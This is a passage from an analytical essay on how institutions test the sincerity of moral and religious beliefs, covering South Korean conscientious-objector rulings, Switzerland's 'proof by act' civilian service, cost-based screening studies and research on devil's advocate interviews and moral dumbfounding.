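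Brady argues that this would be safe in prison because most religious accommodations are unattractive. One state's kosher meals consisted of a fruit, a vegetable, a granola bar and a liquid supplement, three times a day. Officials also watch prisoners closely enough to notice someone who never prays. His test would probably protect Saul and exclude Ananias. It works less well for recent converts and private believers, since both may look like people who claimed a faith only once kosher food was available.

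### South Korea's test for objectors

The most extensive recent use of consistency tests has been in South Korea, where a sincere man could go to prison if a court misjudged him. Until 2018, courts jailed men who refused military service whether or not they were sincere. In *Punitive Fairness and the Freedom of Conscience*, Oh (2026) puts the number convicted since the Korean War at nearly 19,000. Most objectors were Jehovah's Witnesses. In June 2018 the Constitutional Court told lawmakers to create a civilian alternative, and in November the Supreme Court ruled that sincere objectors had committed no crime, so judges then had to decide who was sincere.

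The Supreme Court of Korea (2018) required a belief to be deep, firm and sincere. A deep belief influences everything a person thinks and does, a firm one does not change easily, and a sincere one involves no lies or compromise to suit the circumstances. The court added that a man who acts inconsistently across situations on matters related to his belief can hardly be sincere, even if the belief is deep and firm.

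Taken literally, this is much stricter than Posner's approach. Saul would fail because of the prime rib, and few people have any belief that governs their whole lives. The court also listed the kinds of evidence that judges should consider for religious objectors, including:

- whether the religion's doctrine commands members to refuse service, and whether they do refuse
- whether the religion recognises the man as a member, and whether he knows and follows its teachings
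- when and why he joined, how long he has believed, and what he has done in practice.

The judges also wanted to look at any objector's upbringing, school life and social experience, but they gave no similar list for secular objectors. American courts, by contrast, have refused to infer that a draft objector was insincere just because he ignored some of his religion's teachings.

The objector in the 2018 case fitted the list well. He had been baptised at 13 and had refused to enlist since about 2003. His father and younger brother had both gone to prison for refusing, and he risked prison too, with a wife and two small children to support.

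### Pacifists who play shooting games

After the 2018 ruling, the national prosecutors' office issued guidelines for telling true objectors from false ones, and one criterion was whether a man played shooting games online. Several cases were decided partly on this evidence.

In January 2024 the Supreme Court upheld an 18-month prison sentence for a man who said he opposed violence and war on non-religious grounds. The Asia Business Daily's *"Opposing Violence and War" but Enjoying 'War Games'* reports that he regularly played Battlegrounds, a game in which players shoot each other until one survives. The trial court accepted that killing a character on a screen differs from killing a person, but still saw the game as a reason to doubt him. It also noted that he had never told the authorities of his objection or taken part in anti-war or non-violence activities. The court did not accept his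 complaints about corruption and unjust orders in the army as grounds for conscientious objection.

Courts have reached different verdicts on Jehovah's Witnesses who played video games. Kim's *Shooting game unrelated to conscientious objector's religious conviction* describes two Witnesses whom a Seoul court acquitted in 2019. The judges reasoned that the men had played while growing up and that the games took place in a virtual world. Choi's *FIFA, KartRider, and Other Games* reports another acquittal in 2021, but that man had played football, racing and fantasy games that the court did not consider very violent. Baek's *Resuming Religious Activities After Enlistment Notice* describes a Witness who played shooting games, including Battlegrounds, and was convicted.

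| Objector | Games | Other evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Witnesses, 2019 | Shooting games | Religious activity since childhood; school records that fitted their faith | Acquitted |
| Witness, 2020 | Shooting games, including Battlegrounds | Returned to religious activity after nine years, soon after the law changed; seven offences, including extortion | 10 months, suspended |
| Witness, 2021 | FIFA, KartRider, MapleStory | Baptised at 11; whole family were Witnesses | Acquitted |
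| Secular pacifist, 2024 | Battlegrounds | No activism; no earlier statement to the authorities; complaints about army life | 18 months in prison |

The results match the other evidence better than the games. The men with long records of belief went free, and the men without them did not, including one Witness. So it would be wrong to say that South Korean courts forgive Witnesses for playing shooting games and jail pacifists for it. A fairer comparison would need a secular objector with years of activism who also played Battlegrounds, and none of these men fits that description.

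The gaming evidence is still weak. It could help a court only if pretenders play shooting games more often than sincere pacifists do, and the reported rulings include no estimate of either rate. Millions of people who would never hurt anyone enjoy these games. The Seoul court disregarded the games because their violence is not real, and that reason applies just as well to a secular pacifist.

Records of belief are better evidence, but some groups can produce them much more easily than others. A Witness's congregation can confirm when he was baptised and how often he attended. A man who privately decided at 15 that he could never shoot anyone may have nothing to show. Jeon (2021), in *The "Truthfulness Standard" on One's Belief in Nonviolence*, makes this point about secular objectors in general. In 2019 the Supreme Court upheld a one-year sentence for a 28-year-old who, according to the trial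 court, had not expressed his belief until he faced conscription. He may have invented the belief, or he may just have had no reason to mention it before he was asked to carry a gun.

Jehovah's Witnesses do not pass automatically, however. The Supreme Court of Korea (2020) wrote that professing a religion was not enough, and overturned a religious objector's acquittal because the lower court had accepted his claim without examining evidence about him in particular.

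### Objectors without a congregation

Some objectors who were not Witnesses have persuaded the courts. In February 2021 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of a man who had completed his military service and then refused reserve training. He said he had been wary of violence since childhood and had joined the army only because his mother persuaded him. The courts accepted his explanation, though he would have failed a crude consistency test because he had already done what he called wrong.

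On the same day, the court upheld 18-month sentences for two other secular objectors. Jeon reports that the judges thought Hong Jeong-hun mainly disliked the army's authoritarian culture. They rejected Oh Gyeong-taek's claim because he did not oppose all wars and might use force depending on its purpose. But a man can sincerely believe that some wars are just. As with Thomas, the judges treated a belief that allows exceptions as though it were a weakly held belief that allows none. A country may have good reasons to excuse only complete pacifists, but that rule defines which beliefs qualify, and failing to meet it is little evidence that Oh was insincere.

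In June 2021, the court for the first time accepted a refusal of active duty from someone who was not a Jehovah's Witness. The objector, 34-year-old Jeong, described himself as a Christian and a queer feminist, so his case was not purely secular. The Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that he documented his part in prayer meetings for peace in Palestine, a peace pilgrimage on the island of Jeju, and rallies for women whom the Japanese army had forced into sexual slavery. He also submitted articles from his college newspaper and his graduate thesis on feminism. Prosecutors asked for his school records to look for signs of violence. His lawyer said investigators had traced his phone's location for a year to check whether he took part in religious activities. Baek adds in *Active Duty Enlistment Rejected by "Pacifist and Reversal Advocate* that the appeal court found his beliefs deeply rooted and saw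 little sign that they were strategic.

Jeong's evidence was strong because most pretenders would not have spent years on activism before they needed it. But few sincere people could match it. A factory worker with the same objection to killing might never have written an article or travelled to a peace march. Courts that come to expect such a record will rarely accept pretenders, but they will also reject sincere men who were less publicly active.

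### Counting the objectors

South Korea introduced a civilian alternative to military service in 2020. A review committee decides who qualifies, and those accepted work in prisons for 36 months, twice as long as an ordinary soldier serves. The Constitutional Court upheld this arrangement by five votes to four in 2024. Kim reports in *35 "Conscientious Objectors" Receive First Alternative Service Decision... Working in Prison* that the committee assesses religious applicants on their formal membership, doctrine, reasons for joining and way of life. For applicants with personal beliefs, it considers when and why the belief formed, whether it has been consistent, and whether the person has acted against it.

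In the first year, 2,173 people applied and the committee recognised 1,419. Of these, 805 qualified automatically because courts had already acquitted them, and 614 passed a review. Yang reports in *Over 1,400 Individuals Recognized for Alternative Service in One Year* that only four of the people whose reviews were complete had objected on personal rather than religious grounds. That figure does not establish bias, because it does not show how many secular applicants there were or how many were refused.

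Secular objectors were rare before the committee existed. According to the *2020 Defence White Paper* from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, 10,525 men refused service between 2001 and June 2018, of whom 10,454 were Jehovah's Witnesses and 71, or 0.7 percent, refused because of personal beliefs. If the 614 people who passed a review had the same mix, about four would have been secular objectors, which is consistent with Yang's figure.

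This comparison does not rule out bias. Refusing before 2018 usually meant prison, and Witnesses had a community that expected and supported refusal. Secular objectors may have been more likely to serve despite their objections, so the old figures could understate how many there were. Alternative service might also have attracted secular applicants who withdrew or were still waiting for a decision.

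The committee rarely refused anyone outright. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Alternative Service Denied to Conscientious Objector Convicted of Sexual Crime*, it had received 2,116 applications by May 2021, accepted 1,208 and rejected one. The rejected man had been convicted of a digital sex crime, which the committee judged to contradict his professed love of his neighbour. The committee had also dismissed two applications for missing documents, applicants had withdrawn 24, and 881 were pending. It could therefore have made at most one false rejection by then, but the pending applications may have included hard cases. Neither set of figures gives applications, withdrawals and refusals separately for religious and personal beliefs, so we can't compare the two groups' pass rates, and the four secular cases are too few to show bias or fairness.

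### Consistency between answers

Some consistency tests compare a person's answers with one another rather than with the person's conduct. Survey firms and companies that check annotators, for example, ask the same question in different words. Most people's answers shift a little with the wording, but those of one group that critics worry about may shift less.

In 2008, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble. They sometimes described the sure option as keeping part of a sum and sometimes as losing the rest, though the amounts were the same. People generally gamble more when the sure option is described as a loss. The wording swayed the autistic participants less.

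If the same is true of moral questions, a filter that rejects people whose answers change with the wording would reject autistic people less often than others, whatever an interviewer might make of their manner. This is only a possibility, because the study was small and concerned money. The study also has no bearing on tests that compare what people say with what they do. People with ADHD, for example, often have trouble carrying out their plans, and a tester could mistake that for a lack of conviction.

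## Do cost tests measure conviction or means?

Giving something up is often better evidence of sincerity than keeping a rule or answering questions well. Eddie Thomas lost his wages when he quit rather than build tank turrets, and a man only pretending to object would have lost them too. Cost tests rely on this reasoning, but its strength depends on how much each person has to lose.

### How a sacrifice separates believers from pretenders

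In economics and biology, a costly signal is a sacrifice that reveals something hidden about the person who makes it. Suppose a government sells exemptions from military service. A pretender wants one because he would rather stay at home. A believer may want that too, but he also wants to avoid doing something he thinks is wrong, so the exemption is worth more to him. If the government sets the price between those two values, believers pay and pretenders don't, so officials can tell them apart without questioning anyone. They learn nothing if the price is so low that everyone pays or so high that nobody does.

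A sacrifice, however large, is good evidence of belief only if it would be worth making for a believer but not for anyone else. A singer who fasts for a week in front of a film crew goes hungry, but the publicity might make the fast worthwhile even if she cares nothing for the cause.

Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, used a similar idea to explain why religions with strange rules and seemingly wasteful prohibitions do so well. He modelled a religion as a club in which each member benefits when the others take part. Such a club attracts free riders, who enjoy the singing and mutual help but contribute little. A rule that requires odd clothing or forbids certain foods makes life outside the club harder, which puts off people who are only half interested. Iannaccone concluded that rational members could be better off with such rules.

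In an experiment described by Oxford University Press (2013), players could keep their money or contribute it to a group, which multiplied the contributions and shared them out. They could also choose which group to join, and in the "high sacrifice" groups each dollar a player kept was worth only 55 cents. Free riders tended to avoid those groups. But the players who joined also had less reason to keep their money, so the rule would have raised contributions even without driving anyone away. Similarly, a member of a strict religion who spends every evening at the temple might be unusually devout, or might have few other places to go.

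People learn most of their beliefs from others, who may mislead them by professing things they do not believe. In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, the anthropologist Henrich argued that we therefore pay special attention to actions that would be against the interests of someone who did not hold the professed belief. If a woman says the river water is safe and then gives it to her children, her neighbours will probably believe her. She loses nothing by doing this if she believes what she says, so a display can be convincing without hurting the believer. If Henrich is right, jurors and officials will also tend to find sacrifices persuasive, whether or not a rule requires them to look for any.

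### The same price for people with unequal means

A thousand dollars is a much bigger sacrifice for some people than for others. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which treats a person's welfare as the natural logarithm of their money. The welfare cost of giving away an amount g out of wealth W is then:

welfare cost = ln(W) − ln(W − g)

Someone with $5,000 who gives away $1,000 loses ln(5,000/4,000), or about 0.223, in welfare. Someone with $100,000 who gives away the same amount loses ln(100,000/99,000), or about 0.010. The poorer person's welfare loss is about 22 times as large.

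The ratio depends on how fast we assume the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth rises. If every dollar added the same amount of welfare, the ratio would be 1. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square of wealth, a steeper decline that economists also use, the ratio would be nearly 500.

Suppose a believer would give up at most 10 percent of what he has for an exemption, and a pretender at most 3 percent. These percentages are invented for illustration.

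| Person | Most he would pay | Pays $300? | Pays $1,000? | Pays $5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer with $5,000 | $500 | Yes | No | No |
| Pretender with $5,000 | $150 | No | No | No |
| Believer with $100,000 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pretender with $100,000 | $3,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

At $1,000, both rich men pay and neither poor man does, so the test sorts them by wealth rather than belief. At $300 it falsely accepts the rich pretender, and at $5,000 it falsely rejects the poor believer. No single price can exclude the rich pretender and still admit the poor believer, because the pretender would pay up to $3,000 and the believer no more than $500. With these percentages, one price can work for both groups only if the richer people have less than about 3.3 times as much as the poorer ones.

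Testers usually look at what a person has already given up instead of charging a price, but this also mistakes means for conviction. Under logarithmic utility, giving $50 reduces the welfare of someone with $5,000 as much as giving $1,000 reduces the welfare of someone with $100,000. A tester who compares the amounts will think the second donor is far more committed.

Many of the sacrifices people make for their beliefs are not financial. A salaried worker can take an afternoon off for a vigil, while someone paid by the hour loses wages and perhaps the job. A person with diabetes may be unable to fast safely, and a wheelchair user may be unable to join a peace march over rough ground. A citizen at a sit-in risks a fine, but a student on a visa may have to leave the country. Someone who lives in company housing, or whose family depends on a hostile relative, can lose a great deal just by saying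 what she thinks.

Caring duties raise a further problem, because the cost may fall on someone else. A hypothetical colleague who shared Thomas's beliefs and had five children might have stayed on the turret line because he thought it would be worse to leave his children without an income. A tester would conclude that he put comfort before conscience, when he had acted on a moral conviction about his duty to his children that outweighed his objection to the work.

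If a person with a lot to lose makes a sacrifice anyway, that is very strong evidence of sincerity. Not making one is only weak evidence of insincerity, because many sincere people in the same position would not make one either.

Some moral views require no visible sacrifice. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong can give it up, but someone who concludes after careful thought that eating meat is permissible has nothing to give up. The same is true of a person who believes assisted dying should be legal and never faces the choice, or a vegetarian who never liked the taste of meat. In general, people can show belief in a prohibition more easily than belief in a permission. A developer who weighted annotators' moral views by what they had sacrificed for them would therefore give extra influence to views that forbid things.

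### Switzerland's "proof by act"

Switzerland uses a cost test to decide who may do civilian instead of military service. Until 2009, objectors had to write down their reasons and defend them before a commission. Parliament abolished this examination of conscience, partly because it favoured well-educated applicants. Since 1 April 2009, an applicant has only had to declare a conflict of conscience and accept civilian service 1.5 times as long as the military service he has left, so an ordinary soldier's 260 days became 390. The Swiss call this the *Tatbeweis*, or proof by act.

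Before the reform, objectors already had to serve 1.5 times as long as soldiers, and parliament rejected proposals to raise the figure. The reform removed the examination but left the length of service unchanged, so the change in applications is unusually good evidence of the examination's effect. According to the Swiss government's report *Auswirkungen der Tatbeweislösung beim Zivildienst* (2010), 1,946 men applied in 2008 and 8,589 in the first twelve months of the new system. The government had expected about 2,500 a year, because officials wrongly thought that the longer service put people off more than the examination did.

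Applicants also became more likely to succeed, with admissions going from 84 percent of applications in 2008 to 98 percent or more under the new system. But this explains little of the rise, most of which came from men who had not applied before. A study of the commission's refusals would therefore have missed most of the examination's effect.

The Bundesrat thought that the examination might have kept out sincere men, or that its removal might have let in insincere ones. It reported that men whose background, education or abilities had kept them away from the examination were now applying, and that a growing share of those in civilian service had little education or came from migrant families. It gave no figures, so we can't tell how much of the rise these men account for.

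A second government report, the EVD's *Auswirkungen der Tatbeweislösung beim Zivildienst* (2012), said that many men with real objections had avoided the examination by getting a medical discharge. Medical discharges seemed to have fallen as civilian service grew, offsetting about two thirds of the increase. But a third report, the Bundesrat's *Auswirkungen der Tatbeweislösung beim Zivildienst* (2014), used new army figures and withdrew the claim that the fall had offset the growth. Sincere men may still have taken the medical route, but these statistics are no longer evidence that they did.

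Some evidence also suggests that many applicants had other motives. In 2011, army psychologists interviewed 452 recruits who had applied during basic training. The recruits most often mentioned conditions in the army, such as the daily routine and their superiors, and almost half mentioned pressure to train for a higher rank. In a later survey, the *Studie über die Motivlage zum Wechsel in den Zivildienst*, 56 percent of those in civilian service were inclined to think that Switzerland needs an army, compared with 77 percent of soldiers.

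None of this shows they were insincere. A man may think his country needs an army and still be unable to shoot anyone, just as he may want hospitals without being able to perform surgery. He may also have two motives. The Bundesrat pointed out that a recruit who calls the army useless might be bored or might believe he has a duty to do something useful with his life, and that only a long and skilled conversation could settle which.

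In February 2011 the government made civilian service less attractive by halving the maximum expenses, adding a four-week waiting period, and limiting each man to two fields of work. Admissions in the next twelve months were 4,459, down 48 percent from the first year of the new system. Lower expenses should not change anyone's conscience, but they could have put off sincere men who were short of money as well as pretenders. Part of the drop may also have happened without these changes, because half of the first year's applicants had already finished basic training, and the Bundesrat had expected the number of such applicants to fall once the system was no longer new.

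| Year | Admissions to civilian service |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,632 |
| 2009 (examination ends in April) | 6,720 |
| 2010 | 6,826 |
| 2011 (service made less attractive) | 4,670 |
| 2012 | 5,139 |
| 2013 | 5,423 |
| 2024 | 6,799 |
| 2025 | 7,211 |

The EVD argued that making civilian service even longer would not single out applicants without a conflict of conscience, because it would deter everyone. This goes a little too far, because if sincere objectors care more about avoiding the army, longer service should deter more pretenders than believers among men in otherwise similar circumstances. But the 2010 report notes that long absences can hurt employees and the self-employed, while some unemployed men see civilian service as a good alternative to having no job. Longer service could therefore turn away a sincere, self-employed plumber and still attract an insincere man who is out of work.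 The cost test does not always work against people with little money, because some of them have less to lose by being away.

Nearly all applicants complete the service they agree to. The Bundesamt für Zivildienst (2026), the federal office that runs civilian service, reports that 98.3 percent of the men whose obligation ended in 2024 had completed all their days. In practice, the ratio of civilian to army service has been higher than the official 1.5. According to the 2014 report, men leaving civilian service had served 382 days on average, compared with 208 for men leaving the army, who often did not complete their 260.

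### Tighter rules in 2026

The 7,211 admissions in 2025 were a record. The government and parliament considered this too many, and supporters of tighter rules said that civilian service had become a comfortable alternative to the army, according to SRF's *Der Wechsel vom Militär in den Zivildienst wird erschwert*. On 14 June 2026, 52.5 percent of voters approved an amendment with six changes:

- Everyone who transfers must serve at least 150 days.
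- Officers and senior non-commissioned officers must serve 1.5 times their remaining days, up from 1.1.
- Nobody may do an assignment that requires medical, dental or veterinary studies.
- Soldiers who have completed all their training days can no longer transfer, unless the army calls them up for active or support duty.
- After their first assignment, men must serve every year until they finish.
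- Men who apply before or during basic training must complete a 180-day assignment by the end of the year after admission.

The 150-day minimum mostly affects men who change their minds late. A soldier who has done four annual refresher courses has 43 days left. Under the old rule he could transfer and serve 65 days, but now he must serve 150, about 3.5 times his remaining army service. A man who objects before basic training still serves 1.5 times as long as he would have in the army. There is no reason to think late objectors are that much less sincere, and the EVD had pointed out that conscience can change during service. The government's stated aim was to keep soldiers the army had already trained, which may be a good reason to require more days but has little to do with sincerity.

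The rule barring medical students from medical assignments makes more sense as a test. Without it, they could use civilian service to gain experience in their own field, which would appeal to them whether or not they had a conflict of conscience. The rule reduces the incentive to pretend without lengthening service for sincere students, who can still serve elsewhere.

Switzerland may also bring back its old examination of conscience. Swissinfo's *Schweizer Stimmende sagen mit 52,5 Prozent Ja zum Zivildienstgesetz* reports that the lower house of parliament has asked the government to study doing so.

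### West Germany's longer service

West Germany had made a similar change in 1984. Until then, objectors had to defend their reasons before a board. The new law let most men who had not yet served apply in writing, and it lengthened civilian service from 16 months to 20, compared with 15 months in the army. Soldiers who objected still faced an oral examination. Applications fell in the first year but eventually passed their old level.

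The West German case is harder to interpret than the Swiss one because the country removed most oral examinations and lengthened substitute service at the same time. Applicants also still had to write out their reasons, so the process still tested how well they could express themselves. In 1985 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law, with two judges dissenting, and accepted willingness to do the longer service as a sign of a genuine decision of conscience. The constitution bars substitute service from lasting longer than military service, but the majority reasoned that soldiers could also be called back for reserve exercises.

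### What happens when applying for benefits gets harder

Neither country measured how many sincere men its cost test turned away. The closest measured comparison comes from public benefits, where economists have studied whether burdensome applications keep out the people who need help least. Need is easier to check than belief, so researchers can find out whether the people who gave up needed help.

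In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied the closure of local Social Security offices, which help people in the United States apply for disability benefits. They compared areas that lost an office with areas that lost theirs later. After a closure, the number of people nearby who received disability benefits fell by 16 percent. Applications fell by only about 10 percent, so the people who dropped out were more likely than average to have qualified. The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low previous earnings. Crowding at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than the longer journey.

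Alatas, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in *Self-Targeting* (2016), an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages. In some villages, officials chose which households to assess for a cash benefit and enrolled those that passed a test of their assets. In others, people had to go to a registration site to apply, and then take the same test. The households that received money were substantially poorer in the villages where people had to apply. Making it harder to apply, by moving the site further away or requiring both spouses to attend, did not improve the results.

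The burden in Indonesia was small, and it came before the asset test. Better-off people expected to fail that test, so most of them saw no point in queuing, while poor people expected a better chance of passing and went. In the United States, the burden included a complicated claim and less help with it. Poor health or little schooling makes such a claim harder to complete, so the burden was heaviest for some of the people the programme was meant for.

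A small hurdle could work in a sincerity test as it did in Indonesia if pretenders expected a later check to catch them. A prisoner with no interest in Islam might not bother to fill in a form for Ramadan meals if he knew that guards would notice him eating lunch. Swiss applicants faced no such check, since nearly all of them were accepted, so any screening had to come from the length of the service.

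The American result suggests that burdens that depend on education, health or free time, such as collecting letters, taking unpaid leave or travelling to a hearing, will probably discourage sincere people with few resources first. The Indonesian burden had another advantage that does not carry over to sincerity tests. The programme was designed to find poor people, who often lose less income than others by spending a morning in a queue, but a sincerity test is not meant to select for that. Both studies are evidence about how burdens work, but neither measured belief, so they don't show how many sincere believers a particular cost test rejects.

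### Can testers scale the cost to means?

A defender of cost tests might reply that the problem is charging everyone the same price. Some countries already set fines according to income, and a tester could scale sacrifices in a similar way. In the earlier example, a price of 5 percent of what each man has would separate the believers from the pretenders. The poor believer would pay $250, the rich believer would pay $5,000, and neither pretender would pay anything. Under logarithmic utility, giving up the same percentage also reduces everyone's welfare by the same amount.

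The repair depends on measuring means fairly well. Suppose a third believer has $5,000 on paper but only $2,400 after urgent debts. The official charges him $250, which is more than 10 percent of what he has, so he refuses and the test rejects him. The test could also accept a pretender who hides enough of his wealth. And if people close to poverty lose even more welfare than the logarithm implies, 5 percent is still too much for someone who would have to skip meals to pay it.

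Non-financial burdens are harder to scale. Deportation cannot be imposed in proportion to a person's means, and an official cannot easily work out how many days away from a disabled child would burden a parent as much as 130 extra days would burden a single man. Switzerland partly addresses this problem by compensating men for earnings lost during service, so that they mainly give up time. That is fairer than a fee, but it does little for a man whose customers go elsewhere while he is away.

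Once a sacrifice has been made, the tester can only adjust how to interpret it. A judge could ask what a claimant was able to give up, and give a poor person's small donation as much weight as a rich person's large one. This would correct the crudest mistake, but the claimant would have to disclose her debts, illnesses or immigration status and explain why they kept her from doing more. People who find it hard to explain themselves could then fail the cost test as well.

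Even a perfectly scaled burden has to be heavy enough to deter pretenders, and sincere people bear it too. A tester can reduce this hardship by choosing requirements that believers hardly mind. A pacifist who wants to help people may not resent working in a hospital, while a man who only wanted to stay at home gains little by pretending to be a pacifist. The more closely the required act matches the professed belief, the less the tester needs to rely on hardship. A close match is easier to arrange for a pacifist than for someone whose belief doesn't call for any particular action.

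## Do articulacy tests mistake fluency for conviction?

A person who has lived with a moral view for years can usually say something about it. A vegetarian has explained herself at family dinners, and a pacifist has been asked more than once whether he would have fought Hitler. A pretender can memorise an argument but may have nothing to say when asked a question he did not prepare for. An articulacy test also demands less of sincere people than most tests that require a sacrifice do. Half an hour of talking is easier than a year of civilian service, and a poor man can manage it as well as a rich one if he is equally articulate.

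### Are reasons hard to fake?

Psychologists have tested this idea with the "devil's advocate" interview, which *Detecting true and false opinions* (2010) proposed as a way to catch people lying about their views. The interviewer asks for all the reasons that led the person to an opinion, then for all the reasons against it. Most people know the arguments for their own side better, so a truthful person should answer the first question better than the second. A pretender actually holds the opposite opinion, so his first answer should be less convincing than a truthful person's. He will also try to make his two answers about equally good, because a much better second answer would give him away.

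In the latest experiment, Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing lying about opinions through extending the devil's advocate interview protocol*, interviewed 171 people, mostly recruited through a university, about subjects such as abortion, immigration and Covid vaccines. They picked a subject on which each person had a strong opinion, then told 87 people to argue for their own opinion and 84 to argue for the opposite. Everyone had unlimited time to prepare and expected to enter a prize draw if the interviewer believed them. The truthful people gave more eloquent and passionate reasons for their professed view, and their two answers differed more. Mann, Vrij and colleagues (2023), in *All mouth and trousers?*, found much the same with 110 people and opinions about protesters, except that answers to the second question did not differ between the groups as predicted. The researchers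 thought they had made that question too simple.

There is evidence that conviction affects how people argue, but it is less clear how many individuals a tester would judge correctly. Leal and colleagues note that a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between two groups counts as large, and equate it with 79 percent accuracy. But 79 percent is the share of truthful people who would score above the average liar. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the tester sets the cutoff halfway between the averages, he will judge only about 66 percent of people correctly and reject about a third of the sincere ones.

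A draft board would also face better-prepared pretenders than the volunteers, who had little at stake and no reason to rehearse for weeks. A man who wants to avoid the army may have months to practise with friends.

The method is fairer to poor speakers than an ordinary interview because the interviewer compares each person's two answers. Someone who speaks badly about everything can still pass if he argues better for his own side than for the other. Most boards and employers have no second answer to compare, so they judge only whether the explanation is good. But under this method, someone who changed her mind after years on the other side, or who has studied her opponents' arguments carefully, might argue both sides equally well and look like a pretender.

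The "eloquence" score in these experiments also includes plausibility, which the raters judged partly by whether an answer sounded reasonable. This probably did little harm when the opinions were common. But *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, which recommends plausibility as a sign of truthfulness, explains that testers treat unconventional behaviour as implausible. A tester who did the same with moral views would be judging whether a view is reasonable, when a sincerity test should judge whether the person holds it.

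### People who condemn something but cannot say why

The articulacy test assumes that people who hold a moral view have reasons for it and can state them. A famous experiment, reported in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy 2000), seemed to show that this is often false. The researchers told about 30 University of Virginia students a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. Julie and Mark use two kinds of contraception, keep the sex secret, and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students called it wrong. An interviewer then challenged their reasons. If a student mentioned birth defects, he pointed to the contraception, and if a student said the pair would be hurt, he replied that the story ruled this out. Many students ran out of reasons but did not change their minds. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, which means keeping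 a moral judgement stubbornly, and with some puzzlement, when one has no reasons to support it.

The same students had less trouble explaining their judgement of Heinz, a man who steals a drug to save his wife's life. According to counts quoted in the lecture slides *Moral Dumbfounding*, only two students said they could not explain their judgement of Heinz, but 23 said so about Julie and Mark. Whether someone passes an articulacy test therefore depends on the view as well as the speaker. People have heard arguments about stealing to save a life, but few have had to argue that incest is wrong.

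Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that most of these students had reasons all along and did not believe the story's claim that the affair would do no harm. In one experiment, 21 of 28 students disapproved of what Julie and Mark did. They picked reasons from a list and could add their own. The interviewer then briefly told them that no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked for their reasons again.

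None of the students who heard the speech changed their verdict, but 17 dropped at least one reason, and 15 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. At the end, the interviewer asked whether they could believe that the affair would have no bad consequences, and all 21 said no. When he pointed out the inconsistency, the students he asked agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressure to, or thought they had to answer as if the story were true. Several had also dropped reasons that the speech did not address, such as that incest breaks a moral rule.

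In a stricter study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who accepted that the affair was harmless, believed that harmless acts cannot be wrong, and condemned it anyway. Four students fitted this description at first, but only one still did after interviews.

However, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, repeated the interviews and still found dumbfounding, though less often. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, then found it in China, India, and a mixed sample mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. They also argue that Royzman's criteria wrongly excluded about half of the people who really had no reasons.

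| Study | What counted as dumbfounded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Björklund and colleagues, incest story | Still condemned the act after questioning | 68% |
| Royzman and colleagues, interviews | Disapproved, then endorsed having no strong reason | 15 of 21 |
| Royzman and colleagues, stricter study | Condemned the act with no reason they themselves would accept | 1 of 53 |
| McHugh and colleagues (2017), interviews on four stories | Admitted having no reason | 17% |
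| McHugh and colleagues (2023), China, incest story | Chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" | 7 of 42 |
| McHugh and colleagues (2023), India, incest story | Same | 33 of 181 |

The figures in the last two rows may be a little high, because anyone who claimed to have a reason had to type it on the next page, and some people may have wanted to avoid the work.

The dispute matters more to theories of moral judgement than to a judge or draft board. Some sincere people may have no reasons to give, as Haidt's side holds, or they may have reasons but give them up when someone in authority pushes back, as Royzman's side holds. Either way, a questioner hears "I can't explain it" from a person who means what she says. Royzman and colleagues concluded that their interview greatly changed what the students were willing to say but hardly changed what they believed. A hostile cross-examination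 might do the same to a sincere objector, who would have more reason to be intimidated than a student earning course credit.

These experiments did not measure how well the test separates believers from pretenders, because nobody in them was asked to pretend. "It's just wrong" could still be a useful warning sign if pretenders say it much more often than believers do. Nobody doubted the students who could not defend their disapproval of incest, because almost everyone shares it. Someone who said that killing insects is just wrong, and could not explain why, would probably be doubted more.

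### Speech that passes for reasonable

Some people are worse than others at giving reasons in the way listeners expect. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that people learn to make arguments others recognise as reasonable, and that some get far more practice than others. Her paper *Against Deliberation* (1997) criticised the idea that citizens should settle public questions by reasoning together. She also argued that some people are ignored even when they argue well. Part of her evidence came from research on American juries, in which men tended to talk more than women, and jurors with high-status jobs were more likely to become foremen.

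The philosopher Iris Marion Young described the favoured style in more detail in her 1996 essay *Communication and the Other*. She wrote that formal discussions reward people who speak assertively, argue step by step from premises to conclusions, and stay calm. Listeners tend to treat anger or tears as a sign that the speaker has lost the argument. Young thought that these habits belong mostly to educated, middle-class white men, and that people mistake them for reason itself. She wanted discussions to make room for greetings, rhetoric and stories.

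In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defined testimonial injustice as what happens when prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. In her main example, from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a white jury refuses to believe the truthful and coherent testimony of Tom Robinson, a Black man. She also described hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make sense of their own experience, or explain it to others, because society has no concept for it. Women whose bosses groped them had this problem before the term "sexual harassment" existed.

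These arguments call for different remedies. If the board does not value a claimant's style of speech, it could learn to disregard style, or let him show his view in another way. If the board disbelieves him because he is poor or Black, coaching him to speak better may achieve nothing, as Robinson's case suggests. And if nobody has a word for what he believes, even a patient and unprejudiced board may not understand him.

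None of the three was writing about sincerity tests, and they offered more arguments and examples than measurements. The style Young describes has some connection with belief, since people who care about a subject tend to think it through. Her argument applies to sincerity tests only if sincere people from some groups use that style less often, which is plausible but needs evidence.

### Did educated objectors do better?

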